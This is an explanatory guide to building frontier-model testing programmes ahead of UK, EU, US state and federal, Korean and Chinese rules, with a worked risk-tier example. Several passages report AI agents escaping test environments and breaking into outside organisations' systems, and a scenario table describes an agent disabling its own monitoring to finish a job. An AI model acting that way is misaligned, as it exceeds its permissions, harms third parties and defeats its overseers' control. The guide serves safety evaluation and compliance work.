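# Preparing Internal Testing and Benchmarking of Powerful AI Systems Ahead of Mandatory Rules

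## What does it mean to prepare tests for rules that are not yet law?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can write software, answer questions about medicine and operate other computer programs, although their developers didn't build them for any of those jobs in particular. That breadth worries governments, because a model that helps a software owner find security flaws can also help a thief find them. Developers therefore test frontier models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. This testing was voluntary at first, but some legislatures now require it and others are debating whether to do the same. An organisation that expects to come under such a rule has to decide how much testing capacity to build before it knows exactly what the rule will require.

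Which models count as frontier AI changes over time. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model that was at the frontier in October 2023 is now far behind it. Under this kind of definition, a company can drop out of the group if it stops developing more capable models.

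### The vocabulary of testing

Most of the terms have a counterpart in ordinary work. Suppose a locksmith hires a gifted apprentice and wants to know what he is like before she sends him out alone.

The locks the apprentice can open are his **capability**. What he does when left to himself, such as whether he tries a stranger's locked door, is his **propensity**. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, an apprentice who could open any safe in the city may never touch one without permission, while a clumsy one may try every door on the street.

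An **evaluation** is any structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards keep it from doing. A **benchmark** is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. For example, the locksmith can screw fifty locks to a board, give the apprentice an hour, and count the open ones. The count means little on its own, but she can compare it with another apprentice's count on the same board, or with the same apprentice's count a year later.

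A **safeguard** is a measure meant to prevent harm, such as a shop rule that he must see proof of address before opening a customer's house. To test the rule, she asks friends to ring late at night with forged gas bills and a story about a crying child. This is **red-teaming**, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm.

She might also wonder how much the apprentice could help a burglar. A **human uplift study** measures whether a model helps people do a harmful task better than they could without it. She gathers sixty people who have never picked a lock, lets thirty of them phone the apprentice, and gives the other thirty only a library and the internet. She needs the second group to tell whether his help made a difference. If both groups get through the door equally often, he adds little to what a burglar could find anyway, however well he did at the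 board.

The comparison fails in one respect, because the locksmith knows roughly what her apprentice has studied, while AI developers do not always know which capabilities a model has until they test it. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its February 2024 response to a public consultation, acknowledges this. Testing a frontier model is often how its developer discovers what it can do, whereas a crash test mostly checks a car that engineers already understand.

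### From promise to expected duty

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments brokered by the White House. That autumn, ahead of the first AI Safety Summit, the UK's technology secretary asked seven frontier companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. *Emerging processes* came out on 27 October as a companion to those policies, for readers who wanted to know what a good policy might contain. It covers nine processes, six of which many of the companies had promised in July.

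| Process | What it involves | Promised in July 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Setting risk thresholds in advance, tying protections to each, and preparing to pause | No |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Testing for several sources of risk throughout a model's life, with outside evaluators as a check | Yes |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Informing governments, other developers and the public about models and incidents | Yes |
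| Security controls | Protecting systems from theft, above all the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) | Yes |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Giving outsiders a clear way to report flaws | Yes |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Watermarks and similar marks | Yes |
| Research on AI risks | Studying the risks and sharing the findings | Yes |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Watching for harmful use after release and acting on it | No |
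| Data input controls and audits | Finding and removing training data likely to add dangerous abilities | No |

None of this was binding. The UK government described the list as a potential menu for a very small number of organisations and warned against reading it as policy that anyone had to enact.

Still, the first process already looks much like a rule. A developer names in advance the results that would trigger protective measures, says what the measures are, and prepares to halt development or release if they are not in place. Officials wanted the triggers to be specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. They also suggested lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a developer would act before its model reached the level of serious concern. They conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests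 to catch every risk reliably, which is still a fair description.

The government also began testing models itself through a new body, the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Leading companies pledged to give it priority access to their systems. The institute is not a regulator, and the government said early on that the institute would not declare any system "safe" because it was unclear whether existing techniques could support such a verdict.

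By February 2024, the UK government expected that all jurisdictions would "in time" want targeted mandatory measures on the design, development and deployment of highly capable general-purpose systems. It suggested that voluntary commitments might not be enough because developers were competing hard to release ever more capable systems, commercial incentives might not match the public good, and voluntary arrangements would be much harder to run if more firms began building such systems. Any rules would cover only the few developers of the most powerful systems. Officials proposed identifying these developers by the amount of computing power used to train a model and by its results on capability benchmarks. A benchmark score could therefore help decide whether the rules applied to a developer.

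In the same response, the government said it would consider legislating if existing protections were no longer adequate, if it had found targeted measures that would work, if it lacked confidence that every relevant company would keep its promises, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. It would also have to be confident that it could reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition. It warned that binding measures introduced too soon might miss the real risks or quickly go out of date.

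### Where the UK stands in December 2026

Nearly three years later the UK has no such law. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including no statutory powers to obtain access to models, no requirement for safety evidence before release, and no independent verification of companies' safety claims. The institute relies on companies' consent, which the MPs pointed out does not guarantee it access to a new model before the public.

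The government sent mixed signals in the autumn about whether it would legislate. In September a spokesperson warned against assuming that the existing framework would always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In early October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly on the grounds that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in the same article, thought this was overstated, because developers who train on unlicensed material risk a civil lawsuit but are not banned from developing models. Days later Narayan told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own products (Narayan, *Artificial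 Intelligence Policy*, 2026). In a speech the same day, he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the change as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. It says detailed rules and consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If the clause passes, much will depend on those detailed rules, which ministers have yet to write.

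In the latest statement on a general duty to test, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal requirement. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he feared Britain would legislate and then lose access to the frontier models. Officials also worry that a new regulator could lose the institute its early access to American systems. Concern about losing access was not among the government's 2024 conditions, and it has more to do with Britain's bargaining position than with the merits of testing. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

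A company would be unwise to stop preparing because of the refusal. Reynolds objected to one country acting alone. A week earlier, the prime minister had urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a global code. Rules elsewhere, especially in the European Union, already bind many of the same developers.

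### Why the work cannot wait for the final text

Legislators usually leave some months between passing a law and applying it. A company that starts preparing only after the law passes may not be ready in time, because it needs tests, people who can run them, a secure place to run them, and results from earlier models for comparison. All of these take months to assemble, and the company may be unable to get results from earlier models if it did not test them at the time.

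Tests quickly become too easy. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that, in the AI Security Institute's tests of hacking and other cyber skills, the length of task a leading model could reliably finish had been doubling every five months since late 2024. That is more than fivefold growth in a year, and the newest models had beaten even that trend. Constantin noted that two OpenAI tools had broken the Institute's hardest hacking test in five hours. A test that looks hard when a law passes may therefore be trivial by the time the law applies. A company needs people who can keep producing harder tests, since buying one good set will not be enough.

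People who know how to run these tests are scarce. Even with the backing of a national government, the institute has brought together just over a hundred technical specialists since 2023. In his October speech, Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. His point about governments also applies to companies, since a duty to test achieves little in a firm where nobody knows how. A common deadline would also make every affected firm recruit from the same small pool of candidates at once.

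The secure environment is the most dangerous part to rush. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have already broken out of test environments. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself reported some of the summer's incidents of agents exceeding their instructions. All three are among the most experienced testers in the world, so a company building its first environment against a deadline should not expect to do better.

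Preparation also includes collecting baselines, the results from earlier models. The UK government listed the capabilities and impacts of previous models among the things that should inform a risk assessment. The five-month doubling shows why, since nobody could have seen that trend by testing one model. A developer can rerun a benchmark on its old models later if it has kept them, along with the software and settings. But it can't recreate the comparison group in an uplift study two years later, because that group uses whatever books, websites and rival AI tools exist at the time. Similarly, a risk assessment written after a release is no evidence of what the company's managers knew when they made the decision.

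Some of what a company builds early will not match the final rules, which is a real drawback. This matters least for baselines, because a record of what a model could do on a given date stays useful whatever a legislature decides.

### Three kinds of organisation

How much of this an organisation needs depends on its place in the chain from developer to user. The UK government illustrated the chain with a hypothetical case in which a firm uses a foreign developer's powerful model to build a tool that shortlists job applicants, then sells the tool to an accountancy firm. The tool rejects a clearly suitable candidate, she brings a discrimination claim, and the investigation traces the problem to biased employment data used to train the original model. The law commonly places liability on the last firm in the chain, here the accountancy firm, which had the least chance of finding the flaw.

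**Developers of frontier models** control the training, hold every version of the model and can test it before anyone outside has used it, including with its safeguards switched off. They need everything described above, and the 2024 proposals for binding measures targeted only them.

**Companies that modify frontier models** may train another developer's model further on their own data, alter its safeguards or connect it to new tools. Any of these changes can make the developer's test results invalid. In 2023 the UK government suggested a new risk assessment after further training, or after a model gains access to tools. At a minimum, such a company should run the same tests before and after its change. It should run the first set early, because the supplier may withdraw the original model. Laws differ on when a change is big enough to give the company the developer's legal duties.

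**Companies that only use frontier models** can test a model in the job they have given it, though they cannot see inside it and should not run uplift studies on weapons. Count Your Pennies could have fed the recruitment tool pairs of applications identical except for the candidate's sex or ethnicity, and compared the shortlists. It could also have asked Quantum for its test results and recorded the answer.

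A company can belong to more than one of these groups. For example, a bank might retrain an openly available model to detect fraud and buy a ready-made assistant for its call centre. The bank is then a modifier of the first system and a user of the second, and it needs a separate plan for each role.

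## Which rules already apply, and which may follow?

The European Union and California already have binding rules on frontier models. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027, and members of the US Congress have proposed three bills that would go further. Nearly all of these rules involve testing, but they differ on who decides whether a company has tested enough.

Rules for frontier models come in three kinds. Under **own-plan rules**, each developer must publish a safety plan and can be fined for breaking it. Under **government standards**, the government writes the requirements and can fine any developer that falls short of them. Under **approval before release**, a developer can't release a model until a regulator has approved it. Some laws mix these kinds.

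### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act mostly sets government standards. Its strictest duties are reserved for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros. Developers estimate their total with a simple formula:

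training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The factor of six reflects the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process each token, plus about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens of text is just over the threshold.

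Legislators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is a weak guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. The European Commission can therefore add a model below the threshold to the group, based partly on its benchmark scores. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception, but it still has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so it needs to keep a running count of the computing it uses during training.

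Article 55 of the Act gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model by standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including red-teaming, and document the work;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the regulator without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the machines it runs on, against attack.

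A provider has to keep up with the state of the art rather than meet a pass mark, so tests that were good enough in 2025 may not be good enough today.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 fills in much of the detail, including how to test, who is responsible and what to record. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, at least until formal European standards exist. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to convince the regulator that its own methods are adequate. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

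These duties mostly don't apply to companies that modify someone else's model. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A bank that retrains a large model to spot fraud will use a tiny fraction of that.

### What the EU's AI Office has done so far

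Providers had a year to adjust before the Commission could penalize them, and that year ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure is the maximum, so a company with €20 billion in annual sales could be fined up to €600 million. Models that were already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

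The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI means general-purpose AI). Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the office very cooperative during the grace year. He reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have used that year to draft their documents and work out whether their models count as systemic risks.

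The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than thirty providers had received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. A provider that answers with half-truths risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the main duties.

Ten days later, when asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In one incident that summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In another, an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations.

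OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents. The EU AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests covering security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews reporting. Legal experts dispute whether the EU AI Act applies to the incidents.

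Part of the difficulty is that the Act defines a "serious" incident by its results, such as a death, grave harm to someone's health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that breaks into a company's computers but does little damage may fall outside the definition. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal think tank LawAI, gives the example of OpenAI, which did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be partly to blame and wants the reporting duty interpreted in line with its purpose. Until the Commission settles the point, a cautious company would report doubtful cases.

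All publicly reported steps so far are requests for information. The office may rely on documents for some time, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the office's powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The UK's institute has nearly three times as many technical specialists but no enforcement powers. Thirty-six people cannot retest every frontier model, so the regulator will first contact most providers with written questions and a deadline for answering them.

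### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws are own-plan rules. The first was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so a developer whose largest model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train has the full Article 55 duties in Europe but none under SB 53.

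The law applies mainly to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, and how it uses outside assessors. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

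When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played in them. Every three months it sends the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop". In practice, these duties require year-round work, so hiring consultants for a month before each launch isn't enough.

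The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. That is small compared with EU fines, which can be set as a percentage of turnover, and a company earning billions will probably worry more about the lawsuit than the fine.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, but sets no minimum for how safe a model must be or how thoroughly the developer must test it. Suppose one company promises that three outside laboratories will test every new model for help with biological weapons, and another promises to "consider appropriate testing". If both run the same single test, the first has broken the law and the second has probably complied. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague plans. Publishing the plans partly offsets this, because journalists, customers and state officials can compare them and question a company whose plan has less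 detail.

The case for this design is that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and empowering the state to check their claims. The report treats the law as a first step and leaves some large questions to officials, including how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort through incident reports. The answers will matter a good deal to testing teams, because vague plans will no longer be the safe choice if California insists on detail.

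New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the March 2026 amendment brought it into line with California's SB 53, according to *The new frontier* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had already noted in February that New York was harmonising with SB 53 instead of adding to a patchwork of state laws.

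Under RAISE, developers must publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified model and justify changes to their frameworks within 30 days, as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* explains. New York is stricter than California on timing and repeat offences. A developer has 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

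Illinois Senate Bill 315 follows the same pattern but adds a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. A developer can write a public summary without detailed records, but an auditor will ask for the test results behind it, so the developer has to keep them.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and implement them. States may go further. On the first day of its new session, California's legislature received bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Courts could also act before legislatures do. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI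 from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

### Promises to the White House

The United States still has no federal law on testing frontier models. The closest equivalent is an accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, the same month he called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". The accord had four commitments but no dates. In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026) set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

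By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed an internal team to monitor model safety, hired an external auditor, and announced a schedule for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

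The accord amounts to an own-plan rule without penalties. It still matters to companies that did not sign it, because six of the largest firms in the industry are about to hire auditors and write internal standards at the same time. Legislators often write leading firms' existing practices into law, as California did with safety frameworks.

Federal testing before release is also voluntary on paper. Shortly before Congress began its June debates, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, Roll Call reported. But the administration has other ways to apply pressure. It put export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 model after learning of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards), and later lifted them. Third Way, a think tank that favours mandatory vetting, complains in *Check Before Launch* that officials never explained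 the decision or what had changed to make the model safe. It adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and met a very different response.

A company can't prepare for a test whose criteria are secret. A binding law could make preparation easier for developers, since it would at least specify what they had to show.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress had not passed any of the main proposals by early December. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. Pressure has grown since then, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

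**The FRONTIER Act** is the closest to the state laws, and the revised version has no binding federal safety standards. An earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) of July, shows how the testing might work. It uses California's figure of 10²⁶ operations but sorts developers by money over the previous three years:

- A *large* developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. It would have to publish a framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it had done so.
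- A *very large* developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. A private "independent verification organisation", licensed by the government, would also assess whether its framework and protections were good enough.

The yearly audit would catch a company that broke its own framework, but a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The verification organisation would instead have to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The government could revoke the organisation's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protections, though the organisation could defend itself by showing that it had warned the developer and recommended the right fixes.

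The July text counts both the original training and later modifications towards the 10²⁶ operations. A company that retrains a very large model may need legal advice on whether it has become a frontier developer.

**The MONITOR Act** would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until it had approval, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to a press release that Targeted News Service republished. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

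**The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill's sponsors have also promised civil penalties and a floor for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards written by government and mandatory, independent audits. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to that request.

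SAFE would also let officials limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities. To show that it was keeping to such a limit, a developer would need baselines from its earlier models.

The choice between private and government testers depends largely on staffing. The federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposal for a similar regime, warns that a requirement to pass federal testing is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every release. But it suggests that, with about five frontier developers to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. That seems right for now, but the argument weakens if the number of frontier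 developers grows or if Congress creates the requirement without funding the testers.

FRONTIER's July text gives large developers a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other duties would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, and give no start date for MONITOR. If Congress passed SAFE in June 2027, most of it would apply from December 2028. By then, models would reliably finish hacking tasks about twelve times as long as they could when the bill passed, if their cyber skills kept doubling at the rate the UK's institute measured.

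The bills will lapse on 3 January, when a new Congress begins, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the bills' chances, but only SAFE has a Republican backer, and the president could veto any of them.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June, takes a rival approach. It would override state laws on AI model development for three years and set up a voluntary federal testing programme, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework proposed up to that point, but harmful on balance because it would override state laws so broadly. Even if it passed, a company's work on SB 53 would still be useful, because the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of this draft, calls for much the same framework.

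### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

In China, a company must already pass a security assessment and register its service before offering the public generative AI capable of influencing public opinion. A national standard in effect since November 2025 includes pass marks. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a random sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. No Western rule is this exact. But the Chinese tests mainly cover forbidden content, including political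 content, so a model could pass them all and still be very good at breaking into computers.

### The duties they share

A company that operates in several of these places does not need a separate testing programme for each, because the developer has to do the same core work whoever makes the final judgement. It must look for severe risks before release, look again after big changes, and keep evidence that someone else can check. The table leaves out the White House accord, which has no legal force, and uses the July text of FRONTIER.

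| Duty | EU AI Act | California and New York | Bills in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess severe risks before release | Yes, by state-of-the-art methods | Yes, by the method in the developer's own framework | Yes; government evaluators do the testing under SAFE, and independent organisations under MONITOR |
| Set risk thresholds in advance | Yes, for companies that follow the Code | Yes, in the framework | In the framework under FRONTIER; government sets safety standards under SAFE |
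| Consider risks inside the company, before or without release | Yes, including risks from development | Yes; California receives a summary every three months | FRONTIER frameworks must cover it; SAFE requires testing before internal use |
| Reassess after a major change | Yes, throughout the model's life | Yes, with a new report for a substantially modified model | Yes, under FRONTIER |
| Involve outsiders | Usually, for companies that follow the Code | Developers disclose how far they did so; Illinois adds a yearly audit | Yes, in all three |
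| Report serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Yes, under SAFE; FRONTIER frameworks must cover the response |
| Keep evidence that others can check | Documents for the AI Office on request | Published framework and a report with each model | Published framework and a yearly audit under FRONTIER |

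## What should be tested, and at what points in a model's life?

The European and American rules require developers to look for severe risks but don't list the tests to run, so each developer has to work out its own, starting from the harms it fears. The most detailed official method is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most capable models. A company that hasn't signed the Code can still use this method for the safety framework that California and New York require.

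Dunmore, a hypothetical developer, sells a model called D3 and is about to spend twelve weeks training a much larger one, D4.

### From a feared harm to a test

Dunmore begins with a list of risks. Under the Code it has to consider threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Four risks go on every company's list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
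- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do.

Nobody can test for "cyber offence" as such, so Measure 2.2 of the Code requires **risk scenarios**, which describe how each harm might come about. In one of Dunmore's scenarios, five criminals with ordinary IT skills want to lock a hospital group's computers and demand a ransom. Measure 3.3 then requires the company to model the risk, including the steps that lead to the harm. The gang has to get a password, spread through the network without setting off alarms, reach the backups and encrypt everything. It can already buy stolen passwords and encryption software, but to spread through the network it would have to hire a skilled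 intruder, which is expensive.

D4 would therefore change this gang's prospects if it could spread through a network on its own, so that is one ability for Dunmore to measure. If D4 only wrote better phishing emails, the gang would still need the intruder.

The company next defines a **risk tier**, the level of ability at which stated protections become necessary. Under Measure 4.1, a tier must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and the company must define at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Dunmore builds forty simulated company networks that would each take an experienced professional about two days to break through. The model reaches Dunmore's tier if it breaks through twenty of them without human help.

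The figure of twenty does not come from a formula. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for demanding measurable tiers without enough practical guidance on how to set them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, also leaves the question to future work. Developers often use human experts as a reference point. If a novice working with the model still does much worse than a specialist, they take that as evidence that a barrier remains. Dunmore's advisers think that a gang whose software succeeds half the time could stop hiring intruders. Dunmore records the reasons for this judgement so that others can challenge them.

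Dunmore can't wait until D4 reaches the tier, because protections take time to build. The Code therefore requires a **safety margin** that allows for improvements after the test, abilities the testers failed to bring out, and safeguards that people bypass. Dunmore tested a family of openly available models on its forty networks and found that each doubling of training compute added roughly four successes. It plans to test D4 at least once every doubling. It also assumes that users will eventually get four more successes out of D4 than its own testers can.

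alert line = tier − growth before the next test − ability the testers missed = 20 − 4 − 4 = 12

Dunmore will act if D4 solves twelve networks. It should also allow for chance variation in the scores. The tier describes D4 without safeguards, so Dunmore leaves possible safeguard failures out of this calculation. It allows for them later, when it decides whether D4 with safeguards is safe enough to sell.

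The size of the margin depends on how often tests are run. If Dunmore tested only at each fourfold increase in compute, it would have to allow eight for growth, and the line would drop to eight. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a similar margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its plan for "early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold that flags when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

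Dunmore goes through the same steps for the other three risks:

| Risk | Scenario | Ability it depends on | Possible tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A small group without laboratory training tries to grow a dangerous pathogen | Explaining to a novice why a procedure failed | The model matches specialists on troubleshooting questions |
| Loss of control | An AI agent inside the company disables its own monitoring to finish a job | Working unaided for long periods and avoiding detection | The model completes a forbidden side task unnoticed in one simulated office out of ten |
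| Harmful manipulation | Chatbots try to change millions of voters' minds before an election | Persuading people over a long conversation | The model shifts volunteers' opinions as far as a professional canvasser does |

These tests can only find dangers that somebody at Dunmore has thought of. The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model to look for behaviour nobody predicted.

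Finally, Dunmore estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, in numbers or in words such as "moderate", and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, Dunmore has to reduce the risk and assess it again before going on. Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which address cases where a developer might proceed because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The EU's AI Office told signatories in July that such clauses are for exceptional circumstances only, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The warning is sensible, since a risk limit gives little protection if a developer can relax it whenever a competitor releases an unsafe system.

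### Three families of assessment

Dunmore still has to choose how to measure each ability. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches, which differ greatly in cost.

A **relative capability assessment** compares the new model with one the developer has already assessed. It consists mostly of automated benchmarks and takes days. If D4 scored below D3 in biology, and D3 was safe to sell without safeguards, D4 would probably be safe in that respect too. The same reasoning applies to a model that is about as capable as its predecessor and will have the same safeguards.

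Benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of how a model would perform in a real attack. This matters little when the model is far below a tier, because it would still be below even if the scores greatly understated its ability. Near a tier, a small rise in the score could mean a real increase in danger. Comparing a model's scores with an earlier model's can also miss a new kind of ability. A model that has just learned to operate a computer may be more dangerous than its predecessor even if it does worse on written questions.

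A **bottleneck assessment** tests the model on the step that experts think is holding attackers back, such as spreading through the hospital's network. Testers usually compare the model with human experts and try to draw out as much of its ability as a real attacker could. For a model near a tier, the assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results look worrying.

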